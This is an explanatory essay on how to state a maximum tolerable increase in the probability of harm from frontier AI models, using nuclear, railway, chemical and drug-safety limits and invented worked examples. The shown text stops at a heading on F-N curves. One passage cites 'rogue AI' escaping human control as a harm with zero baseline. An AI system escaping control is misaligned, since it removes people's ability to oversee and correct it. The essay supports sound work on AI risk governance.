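# Quantifying Acceptable AI Risk: How to State a Maximum Tolerable Increase in the Probability of Harm

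## What a limit on added risk says

A limit on added risk is a rule that an activity must not raise the probability of a named harm by more than a set amount. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and shipping have written numerical limits on risk for decades, but the idea is recent in artificial intelligence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X in economic damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The limit is meant for large decisions that companies make about these models, especially whether to start a big training run and whether to release the resulting model.

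Each of those decisions accepts some risk, whether or not anyone puts a figure on it. Koessler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that releases a system and, in doing so, could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to obtain a biological weapon. A written limit lets people see that figure and debate it.

In symbols, the rule is:

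P(harm with the model) − P(harm at baseline) ≤ Y, over a period T

P(harm with the model) is the probability that the harm happens at least once during the period if the company goes ahead. P(harm at baseline) is the probability of the same harm over the same period if it does not. In both, "harm" replaces the X of the verbal version. Y is the largest increase the rule permits, in percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 3% is one point. T is the length of the period. Without T, neither probability means much, since almost any accident becomes likely over a long enough time. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit the yearly business cycle, but they note that a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a one-year window would miss that harm.

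Read literally, the example's wording counts every large attack in which criminals *use* an AI system, including attacks they would have carried out just as well without it. The subtraction in the symbolic version removes those. This is roughly the equivalent, for probabilities, of the legal "but-for" test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model, which Koessler and colleagues borrow as a minimum condition.

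Anyone who wants to apply the inequality has to settle a good deal more than Y:

- which events count as the harm, how bad they must be, and what link to the model makes them the developer's concern;
- what the baseline includes (no AI at all, today's models, competitors' models), and whether to express the rise as a difference or as a share of the old probability;
- how large Y may be, and who has the standing to choose it;
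- how to divide Y when several developers each release several models a year;
- how to estimate a change in probability that nobody can observe directly;
- what to decide when the estimate is uncertain and its range runs across the limit;
- what developers must actually do, day to day, so that the limit holds.

An invented case makes the gaps easier to see. Suppose a regulator wants a rule about very large cyberattacks. The harm is a cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion in damage, and without the model under review its probability is 2.00% a year. Both numbers are made up. The draft rule so far:

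> Releasing the model must not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion in damage by more than [ ] percentage points above [ ]. [ ] will estimate the increase, and the release may go ahead if [ ].

The wording of the limit is also ambiguous. "Damage" might or might not include customers' lost business, and "without the model" might mean a world with no AI or a world with every model except this one. The 2.00% figure has two decimal places because the disputed increases may be small fractions of a percentage point. It isn't meant as a precise estimate for real cyberattacks.

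### Risk, severity, probability and frequency

Koessler and colleagues follow an international safety standard in defining risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Severity is how bad the harm is, measured in deaths, injuries or dollars. Probability is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the harm happens at all in a stated period. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that risk managers use "likelihood" as another word for probability, although statisticians distinguish the two.

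Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also separates risk from hazard. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a hazard as the potential for harm that comes from a thing's own properties, and risk as the chance that the hazard will harm someone or something of value in a stated way. A model that can write malicious software is a hazard in this sense. The risk it poses depends on who gets access to it and what defences they face.

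Frequency is the average number of times an event happens per year. It is easy to confuse with probability because the two are nearly equal for rare events. If events occur independently at a steady rate of f per year, the probability of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−fT). HSE regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. That frequency corresponds to a yearly probability of 0.02%, so the limit is practically the same whether it is stated as a frequency or a probability.

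For common events, the difference between probability and frequency matters a great deal. An event with a frequency of five a year has a 99.3% probability of happening at least once in a year, and at ten a year the probability is 99.995%. So if a model doubled the number of such attacks from five to ten, the left side of the inequality would grow by less than one percentage point. A limit on added probability suits rare, very large harms like the $10 billion attack. For everyday fraud or small ransomware attacks, a regulator would have to limit the frequency or the total damage instead.

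*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) measures total damage as expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. Added harm is expected harm with AI minus expected harm at the baseline, summed over the routes of attack. Expected harm and the probability of a severe attack can rank the same models differently. A 1% chance of a $10 billion loss and a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss both come to $100 million in expected harm, but only the first raises the probability of a $10 billion attack. A regulator who mainly fears a single catastrophe therefore has reason to set a level of severity and limit the probability of reaching it, as in the draft rule above.

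### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A limit on added risk is a kind of risk threshold, which is a limit set in terms of the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safety measures. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk".

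Koessler and colleagues treat training compute and capabilities as proxies for risk, which is what people care about but is still poorly estimated. Compute is easy to measure but a weak indicator of danger, while capabilities are a better indicator but take more work to test. They argue for risk thresholds partly because these put different risks in the same unit. A company that expresses its biological and cyber risks in the same terms can notice that it is spending heavily on the smaller one. They also argue that a company that fixes its limit beforehand cannot look at an unwelcome estimate and decide that the level was acceptable all along.

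Koessler and colleagues admit that the second argument has a drawback. A company that can no longer adjust the limit in its own favor has more reason to skew its risk estimate. AI risk estimates are easy to skew because there are few past incidents, researchers understand poorly why models fail, and companies know what their models can do but know less than governments about who might attack. This is why, for now, Koessler and colleagues would have companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

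Companies had to take up the question because 16 of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in May 2024 to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had arrived at them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. A closing note allowed thresholds to be defined by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the context of deployment or something else, provided that one could assess whether a model had crossed the threshold.

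Most companies based their thresholds on capabilities, and Ziosi and colleagues found that this was still the usual form in 2026. These thresholds are hard to compare. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's lower threshold, from April 2025, concerns a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. Only Google DeepMind's wording is about an increase in harm, and it gives no number for "severe". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in discussions of biological weapons, has the same problem. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, and without a figure for "meaningful", nobody can enforce the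 standard consistently.

### Limiting the increase or the total

Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on the increase in risk, or marginal risk, for harms that AI makes worse but did not create. For example, criminals were breaking into computers long before language models could help them.

A limit on the increase in risk avoids making a developer answer for software vendors, police forces and criminal gangs it doesn't control, as a cap on total risk would. In the invented case, the probability of a $10 billion attack is already 2.00% a year. If the regulator capped the total at 1%, no developer could release anything, not even a model that adds no risk or one that helps defenders enough to lower the probability to 1.50%. If the cap were 5%, the first developer to release a model could add three percentage points and leave no room for anyone else. However, a regulator who limits only the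 increase has not yet judged whether the original 2.00% was tolerable.

Some harms have a baseline probability of zero. Koessler and colleagues give the example of rogue AI, meaning a system that escapes human control and does damage on its own, which cannot happen without AI. The inequality then becomes P(harm with the model) ≤ Y, so a limit on the increase is also a limit on the total. Likewise, a site with no reactor cannot have a reactor accident, so nuclear regulators can talk about "the risk from the plant" without specifying a baseline. The equivalence is less secure for AI, because once one developer has built a system that might escape control, a second developer can claim that the baseline is no longer zero.

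### The British tolerability framework

The best-known scheme for deciding how much risk is too much came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE did so in 1988, and in 2001 it set out the framework for work hazards in general. It still relies on that framework and states that the principles have not changed.

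The framework uses two lines to divide risks into three regions. A risk above the upper line is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must stop or change unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. A risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, comparable to the risks that people treat as trivial in daily life. A risk between the lines is tolerable if whoever creates it keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). "Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable" and means that society will live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly.

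HSE puts the upper line for an individual's yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". The lower line is 1 in a million for both groups. HSE compares the lower figure with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. The lines already resemble limits on added risk, because each applies to the risk that one activity adds to those a person already faces.

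HSE sets an upper line to protect individuals. It reasons that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no ceiling on risk, so a sufficiently profitable activity could expose a few people to almost anything. Between the two lines, costs do count, but an operator may refuse a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. No formula defines "grossly". Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), starts from a factor of ten for high risks, according to its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). On that factor, an operator would have to pay up to £10 million for a measure whose safety benefit was worth £1 million (again, invented sums).

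The legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies at every level of risk, as ONR explains, although diagrams of the framework usually show ALARP in the middle region only. The regions are a policy for deciding where inspectors spend their time. In practice, much of the pressure to reduce risk comes from this duty, because the upper limits "rarely bite", in HSE's phrase. In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit.

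AI regulators could borrow HSE's structure more easily than its figures. HSE has proposed numerical criteria for only a few kinds of risk, chiefly risks of death, and none for a $10 billion loss. But a regulator could give the draft cyberattack rule two values of Y. A developer could not release a model above the higher value, and could release one between the two only after taking every further precaution whose cost was not grossly out of proportion to the reduction in risk. With a single value and no such duty, the rule would give a developer no reason to reduce an increase already just under the limit.

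A more awkward obstacle for this example is that ONR does not apply its risk framework to security. It considers the threat from a saboteur, an "intelligent adversary", harder to estimate numerically than many safety problems. For security it relies instead on the state's assessment of current threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the targets, and the possible consequences. A cyberattack is also the work of an intelligent adversary. The inequality can still express what a regulator wants, but ONR's objection casts serious doubt on the estimate used in it. Attackers choose their targets and change their methods when defences improve, so past attack rates are a weaker guide to next year's attacks than past failure rates are to next year's pump failures.

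## How other industries limit an increase in risk

Regulators of nuclear plants, railways, toxic chemicals and medicines have all written rules that limit how much risk an activity may add. Each had to decide what to count, what to compare it with, over what period, and how large an increase to allow. Some well-known safety limits cap the failure rate itself instead of the increase over a baseline. For example, Koessler and colleagues cite aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

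### The NRC's safety goals

US law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power since 1954, but Congress left the regulator to define the term. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of ordinary American reactors until 1975. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, two official inquiries told the NRC to state its safety philosophy more clearly. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts, proposed trial goals in 1980. After two drafts and a two-year evaluation, the NRC adopted the final goals in August 1986.

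That version has two goals in words. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a plant, and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and not a significant addition to other risks. Two numerical objectives make this testable:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
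- For people within ten miles, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from cancer due to all other causes.

NRC staff usually take an American's risk of accidental death as about 5 in 10,000 a year and the risk of death from cancer as about 2 in 1,000 a year. A nuclear plant may add up to one-thousandth of each, so it may raise the yearly risk of accidental death by about 5 in 10 million and the yearly risk of death from cancer by about 2 in a million.

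The distances matter as much as the percentage. The 1983 draft measured cancer risk across everyone within 50 miles, which is 25 times the area within ten miles. Since most of the serious exposure would occur close to the plant, averaging over the larger area would have made any plant look safer. The advisory committee argued for ten miles because the objective was supposed to protect individuals. The NRC also covered remote sites by requiring analysts to assume that one person lives within a mile of the plant boundary if nobody does.

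The NRC explained that, at 0.1%, people living or working near a plant would have "no special concern due to the plant's proximity". It added that a larger share would not necessarily be a significant risk. Many industry commenters thought 1% more appropriate. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, had proposed a flat limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on an individual's risk of death, which is five times the cancer objective and 20 times the one for prompt deaths. The NRC therefore chose a share small enough not to concern a plant's neighbors, without trying to calculate the point at which added risk becomes unacceptable.

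The NRC does not license a plant based on these objectives alone. In 1987, the advisory committee recommended that staff use them to judge whether the regulations were adequate, rather than to make decisions about particular plants. The NRC broadly agreed. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similarly indirect use for AI risk thresholds.

The NRC, like ONR in Britain, did not apply its numbers to deliberate harm. Its 1983 statement excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases".

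Nuclear power also comes up in arguments about whether AI is too new for such limits. According to the OECD's account of a workshop at the 2025 AI Action Summit, some participants pointed out that frontier AI changes constantly and has little accident history. Others replied that nuclear power was still new when people began discussing thresholds for it. The history of nuclear regulation gives some support to both points. The British engineer F. R. Farmer suggested a numerical criterion as early as 1967, when commercial reactors were about a decade old. But the NRC didn't set its goals until almost 20 years later, and by then it had a method of estimating whether a plant met them.

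### Regulatory Guide 1.174 and changes to a plant

The safety goals compare the risk with a plant to the risk without one. A more common question is how to judge a change to an existing plant, such as testing a pump less often. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (third revision, 2018), covers such changes when they need the NRC's approval.

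The guide counts two events that precede deaths, rather than deaths themselves, which depend on weather, evacuation and where people live. Core damage (severe overheating of the fuel) stands in for the risk of cancer deaths. A large early release of radioactive material, before people nearby can get away, stands in for the risk of prompt deaths. The period is a reactor-year, or one reactor running for one year. The baseline is the plant as currently built and operated.

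The size of the increase the NRC will consider depends on the plant's total. All figures in the following table are events per million reactor-years.

| Rise in core damage | Rise in large early releases | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Under 0.1 | Considers the request without requiring a figure for the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | Considers it only if the totals are reasonably shown to be under 100 for core damage and under 10 for large early releases |
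| Over 10 | Over 1 | Does not normally consider it |

The operator must satisfy both measures. If there are signs that the plant's total is well above 100, the guide directs attention to ways of reducing the risk, even when the rise is very small.

To estimate the rise, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment: they list the sequences of failures that could damage the core, estimate the frequency of each, and add them up. Suppose an operator wants permission to keep a backup diesel generator out of service for longer repairs. (All the plant figures here are invented.) The sequence that matters begins when the plant loses its outside power supply, which happens 0.03 times a year. Both backup generators then fail, with a probability of 0.002, and the crew fails to restore power in time, with a probability of 0.05. Multiplying these gives

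0.03 × 0.002 × 0.05 = 3 per million reactor-years.

With one generator away for repair more often, the probability of having neither rises to 0.004, and the frequency of the sequence doubles to 6 per million. That increase of 3 puts the request in the middle row, and if the plant's total rises from 40 to 43, it stays well under the ceiling of 100. Suppose also that one in 20 of these accidents leads to a large early release. The frequency of large early releases then rises by 0.15. This increase is also in the middle row, and if the total goes from 2 to 2.15, it stays below the ceiling of 10, so the NRC would consider the request.

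The same change would fail at an older plant with a total of 120, even though it adds the same amount of risk. The older plant's operator could try to offset the increase with a portable generator. If the generator cut the crew's chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.02, the frequency of the sequence would fall from 3 per million before the change to 2.4 per million after it. A change that clearly lowers both measures passes the risk test whatever the plant's total is.

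The ceilings of 100 and 10 come from objectives that the NRC derived from the safety goals, and they already appeared in the draft guide (NRC, 1997). The permitted increases are 1% and 10% of those ceilings. NRC staff acknowledge that a more generous policy could in theory have let operators drop any measure not needed for adequate protection. They chose a stricter one because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry.

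A change that meets the numerical limits must also comply with existing regulations, keep several independent layers of protection and sufficient safety margins, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The NRC describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry" and reviews a request more intensively the closer it comes to one. For operators who are allowed to approve their own changes, however, the lines are firm, and any change that exceeds one must go to the NRC.

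The baseline in this scheme moves because an operator's risk assessment has to reflect earlier changes. Once the generator request is approved, the next request starts from 43. The ceiling on the total stops a long series of small increases, which a limit per change alone would allow to continue indefinitely.

### 10 CFR 50.59 and the "minimal" increase

Nuclear plants make far more changes than the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could review one by one. Section 50.59 of its regulations lets an operator make a change without approval if it meets eight criteria. Four of them prohibit "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. The baseline is the accidents and malfunctions already analyzed in the plant's safety report, which the operator must keep up to date.

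Until 1999, the rule required an application to the NRC for any change that raised the probability of an accident, however slightly. The amended rule allowed minimal increases but gave no number for "minimal", so the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote guidance that the NRC endorsed. Under that guidance, a change that more than doubles the likelihood of a malfunction is more than minimal. An increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is more than minimal if it exceeds a tenth of the remaining gap between that dose and the regulatory limit. If the calculated dose is 5 units and the limit is 25, the gap is 20 and a change may add up to 2. If it adds 2, the gap shrinks to 18 and the next change may add only 1.8, so repeated increases approach the limit but never reach it.

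Operators have mostly relied on engineering judgment to assess increases in accident frequency. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a complete revision of the NRC's rules. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a proposed rule, published on July 16, 2026, that would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunction is no more than minimal. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, gives the limits. Core damage frequency could rise by less than 0.5 per million reactor-years, provided that the total stayed below 100 per million. The frequency of large early releases could rise by less than 0.05 per million reactor-years, provided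 that the total stayed below 10 per million.

These increases are half the lowest step in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the two rules together, the operator alone could approve an increase of up to 0.5. The NRC would decide on larger increases, and the plant's total would also be checked once the increase reached 1. The committee supported the change but was concerned that operators would also have to judge for themselves, with little help from the draft guidance, whether they had kept enough layers of protection and large enough margins. The committee recommended that the NRC audit some of the first self-approved changes.

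The NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. In late October, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported that the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the president's order was a separate rule on the use of test data from government reactor programs. Some operators already have an alternative to the 50.59 criteria, a risk-based method that the NRC announced in June it would accept (Federal Register, 2026). The reforms had not replaced Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the advisory committee described in July as the basis for current reviews, and the proposed rule does not list the safety goals among its major changes.

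### Railways: minimum endogenous mortality and GAMAB

The European railway standard EN 50126 describes three ways to decide whether a new system is safe enough. One is ALARP, the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. The other two, associated with Germany and France, limit an increase in risk.

The German principle, minimum endogenous mortality, uses the death rate of the people least likely to die as its baseline. In developed countries these are children between about 5 and 15, and the standard puts their death rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system must not raise this rate noticeably. In practice, this limits any individual's risk of being killed by the system to 1 in 100,000 a year, a twentieth of the baseline. The usual justification for a twentieth is that a person may be exposed to around 20 technical systems at once. This is slightly odd, because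 20 systems that each used their full allowance would double the children's death rate, which most people would consider a noticeable increase.

The strictness of the limit depends mostly on the choice of baseline. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a twentieth of that is 1 in 400. The rule instead uses the healthiest age group, which makes it 250 times stricter and gives every passenger the protection calculated for a child. The figure of 2 in 10,000 is also fixed, although child mortality in much of western Europe has fallen to around half that level. A limit recalculated from current data would be about half as high.

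The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") requires a new rail system to be at least as safe as an equivalent existing one, so the largest permitted increase in risk is zero. The requirement applies to total risk, so a designer may accept more of one kind of accident in return for fewer of another. For example, a hypothetical metro line has 0.5 deaths per billion passenger-kilometers, with 0.3 from falls onto the track, 0.1 from doors and 0.1 from collisions. A driverless replacement with platform barriers might have rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.2, respectively. It would pass because its total is only 0.4, even though the rate of collision deaths has doubled.

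The unit of comparison can hide an increase. If the new line carries twice as many passengers over the same distances, its deaths per year rise by 60% while its rate per passenger-kilometer falls by 20%. That increase in deaths is defensible for a railway, since the extra passengers get something in return for the risk and many would otherwise have travelled by car. It would be harder to defend if the harm fell on people who never use the product.

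Under GAMAB, a regulator doesn't have to say how many deaths are tolerable, because the public has in effect already accepted the old system. The standard also tightens over time, as each safer system becomes the baseline for the next. But GAMAB only works when an existing system does the same job, as when a city replaces a metro line. A developer whose model can do things no earlier model could may have nothing comparable.

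### Excess cancer risk from chemicals

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates a substance that causes cancer, it usually uses "excess lifetime cancer risk". This is the increase in a person's probability of developing cancer, typically over a 70-year lifetime, compared with the same person's risk without exposure to the substance. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so an excess risk of one in a million raises a person's probability from about 40% to 40.0001%.

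The EPA's acceptable range of risk is one in a million to one in 10,000. Its 1990 rule for cleaning up contaminated land applies that range to exposures that remain after cleanup, with one in a million as the starting point for setting targets. For air pollution, the EPA set out a two-step method in a 1989 decision on benzene. The agency first ordinarily accepts a risk of up to about one in 10,000 for the most exposed person, then looks for ways to bring as many people as possible down to one in a million, taking cost into account. This method built on a 1987 federal court ruling that "safe" did not have to mean free of risk.

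The origin of the one-in-a-million figure is less principled than its fame suggests. In 1973 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was looking for a level of cancer risk from traces of animal drugs in meat that it could treat as practically zero. It first proposed one in 100 million, then settled on one in a million in 1977. Other agencies later adopted the number for quite different exposures.

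The range is wide partly because the number of people exposed varies. An added lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000 would cause, on average, one extra case in a town of 10,000 people, while a risk of one in a million would cause about 340 across the US population of about 340 million. In a 1987 review of 132 federal decisions, Curtis Travis and colleagues found that agencies generally tolerated a risk of one in 10,000 when few people were exposed, but that this fell towards one in a million as the exposed population approached that of the whole country.

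Nobody could detect these increases by counting patients. The town of 10,000 would have about 4,000 cancers anyway, and one more would disappear in ordinary variation. The EPA calculates the increase instead, as

excess risk = average daily dose over a lifetime × slope factor.

The slope factor is the extra lifetime risk per unit of dose. Scientists commonly estimate it by giving animals very large doses and extrapolating the results to small ones. If a hypothetical chemical has a slope factor of 0.05 per milligram per kilogram of body weight a day, a dose of 0.0002 milligrams per kilogram a day adds a lifetime risk of 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The EPA generally uses an upper estimate of the slope, so the real risk is probably lower and may be zero.

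Stating the period prevents some misleading comparisons. The EPA's upper figure of one in 10,000 over 70 years is about 1.4 in a million a year, so the NRC's objective for cancer deaths, 2 in a million a year, is slightly looser. Without the periods, the NRC's objective would look 50 times stricter. The EPA's figure also includes cancers that patients survive.

### Heart risk from diabetes drugs

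The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes medicines is the only one of these limits that required developers to measure the increase in risk in an experiment. The FDA had approved drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lowered blood sugar. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials and reported that rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Since heart disease is a leading cause of death among people with diabetes, a drug that lowered blood sugar but caused heart attacks could do more harm than good.

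In December 2008 the FDA issued guidance that told companies to compare major cardiovascular events, mainly heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease, in patients who took the new drug and in a control group. The measure was the risk ratio, which is the rate of events with the drug divided by the rate without it. The limit applied to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around that ratio, a range that allows for chance in the results:

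- If the upper end was above 1.8, the company had to run a further large trial before approval.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug, but the company generally had to show afterwards that the figure was below 1.3.
- If it was already below 1.3, the company might not need another trial.

The FDA also expected the central estimate to be reassuring, so a drug could not qualify merely by staying under 1.8.

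The two numbers make more sense alongside the amount of data each requires. When the two groups are the same size and *n* is the total number of events in the trial, the upper end of the interval is roughly

observed ratio × e^(3.92/√n).

With 122 events, the multiplier is about 1.43, so the observed ratio must be below about 1.26 to meet the limit of 1.8. With 611 events, the multiplier is about 1.17, so the observed ratio must be below about 1.11 to meet the limit of 1.3. A drug with no effect on the heart would pass nine times out of ten in either case. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 122 events take about 6,100 patient-years and 611 take about 30,500. The looser limit allowed a harmless drug to reach patients after a trial of manageable size, and the stricter limit applied later, once there was time to collect five times as many events.

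By 2018, companies had enrolled well over 100,000 patients in such trials. None of the new drugs turned out to raise the rate of major cardiovascular events beyond the limit, and some lowered the rate. In a trial of empagliflozin published in 2015, the rate was 14% lower than with a placebo, and cardiovascular deaths were 38% lower. The evidence against rosiglitazone also weakened, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug.

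In 2018 an expert committee voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement with no limit on the ratio. In the draft, the FDA asks for safety data from late-stage trials covering at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the drug, including minimum numbers of older patients and of patients with heart or kidney disease.

The FDA could relax the rule only because the trials had taken place, so relaxing it doesn't prove that the rule was unnecessary. The trials also found benefits and harms that nobody had been looking for. In the trial of saxagliptin, the ratio for major cardiovascular events was 1.00, well within the limit, but hospital admissions for heart failure were 27% higher than with a placebo. The main count of events didn't include heart failure, so the drug met the limit despite adding a serious risk.

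### What the rules have in common

| Rule | What is counted | Baseline | Period | Largest increase | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC safety goals, 1986 | Prompt deaths within 1 mile; cancer deaths within 10 miles | Risk of death from other accidents, or from other cancers | A year | 0.1% of the baseline | NRC, mainly when judging its regulations |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Core damage; large early releases | The plant as it now runs | A reactor-year | 10 and 1 per million, if the plant's totals are low enough | NRC |
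| 10 CFR 50.59 | Accidents, malfunctions and their consequences | The plant's current safety report | Mostly a year | "Minimal" | Operator, with NRC inspection |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Deaths of individuals | Lowest death rate of any age group, set at 2 in 10,000 | A year | 1 in 100,000 | Rail safety authority |
| GAMAB | Overall harm from the system | An equivalent existing system | Varies; often per unit of travel | Zero | Rail safety authority |
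| Excess cancer risk | Cancers | The same person without the exposure | 70 years | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | EPA |
| Diabetes drugs, 2008–2020 | Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | Control group in a trial | Length of the trial | Upper bound on the ratio of 1.8 before approval, 1.3 after | FDA |

The permitted increases vary widely. For the hypothetical baseline of a 2.00% yearly probability of a $10 billion cyberattack, the NRC's 0.1% would allow a rise of 0.002 percentage points. The twentieth used for railways would allow 0.10 points, the FDA's ratio of 1.3 would allow 0.60, and GAMAB would allow none. These proportions suited particular harms and baselines and don't automatically apply to others. Picking whichever one gives a convenient answer would be a poor way to set Y.

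The rules are more alike in their structure. Each sets a baseline that the applicant cannot replace with a more favorable one after seeing the risk estimate. The baseline can still change over time, as it does when a plant is modified or a safer metro opens. The draft cyberattack rule still leaves its baseline blank, so a developer could pick whichever comparison made the increase look smallest.

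Each rule also applies to an event that people can recognize when it happens. Core damage and heart attacks have technical definitions, and specialists who disagree about their probability can still agree on whether one has occurred. People don't need to be able to observe the increase in risk, which would be impossible for a one-in-a-million cancer risk. A cyberattack that causes $10 billion in damage could be recognizable in this way, but only if the rule specifies how to add up the damage.

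Finally, these industries specify who makes the decision. Usually the applicant estimates the risk and a regulator judges the estimate. Section 50.59 is the exception. It lets the operator of a nuclear plant approve a change itself, such as replacing a pump, but only if the increase in risk is among the smallest. The operator did not write that rule, and inspectors can check its work. An AI company that sets its own thresholds, estimates its own risks and decides whether to release its own model has more freedom than that operator.

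## Specifying the harm

The draft rule applies to "a cyberattack that causes at least $10 billion in damage". That wording leaves open what "damage" means and what counts as one attack. A month of break-ins by the same gang could count as a single attack or as 200 small ones. Until the rule settles such points, an estimate of the probability doesn't refer to a definite event.

### Deaths, money or an earlier event

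Safety regulators mostly count deaths, which are easy to recognize and which governments already record. Koessler and colleagues suggest that AI regulators might also begin with harms that are relatively easy to measure, as long as they later develop measures for harder ones such as disinformation and social disruption. Money is the obvious unit for damage from cyberattacks, but any figure is an estimate. If an attack halts a shipping company, the total might include the ransom, new computers, the company's lost sales and its customers' spoiled goods. Counting the spoiled goods could raise the total from $3 billion to $10 billion.

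A regulator that cares about both deaths and financial losses needs either a separate limit for each or a rate for converting one into the other. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing one death at about £1 million in its cost-benefit analyses. It took the figure from the government's appraisals of new roads, and thought the value should be higher for risks that people seem especially averse to. It had no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against a quicker one.

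A limit can also apply to an event that comes before the harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think the probability of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but that it is even harder to decide what probability to allow. Acquiring a weapon matters because it may lead to an attack, so the limit depends on how often it does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would tolerate a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The matching limit on acquisition is 0.05 points if one in five groups that acquire a weapon go on to carry out such an attack, and 0.50 points if only one in 50 do. That fraction is still uncertain, but the uncertainty now affects the limit instead of each developer's estimate. This may be an improvement, because the government can estimate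 the fraction once for everyone and knows more about terrorist groups than an AI company does. The NRC did something similar when it used core damage to stand in for cancer deaths.

### Individual and societal risk

Many regulators set separate limits for individual risk, the risk to any one person, and societal risk, the risk of an accident that kills many people. The limit on individual risk is about fairness, since it prevents an activity from putting a few people in great danger for everyone else's benefit. The limit on societal risk is about the size of the disaster.

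Total expected deaths can be high even when each individual's risk is low. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a one in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical failure. If the Dutch buy 1,000 of these cars, they can expect one death in a century. If they buy 10 million, they can expect 100 deaths a year, although each driver's risk is the same.

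A limit on individual risk would be nearly useless against the AI harms that worry governments most. If a model added one percentage point to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people somewhere in the world, the average person's yearly risk of death would rise by roughly one in 800 million, given a population of about eight billion. That is 800 times smaller than the yearly risk of one in a million that HSE treats as broadly acceptable. A limit meant to prevent AI catastrophes therefore has to be a limit on societal risk.

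### One cut-off or an F-N curve

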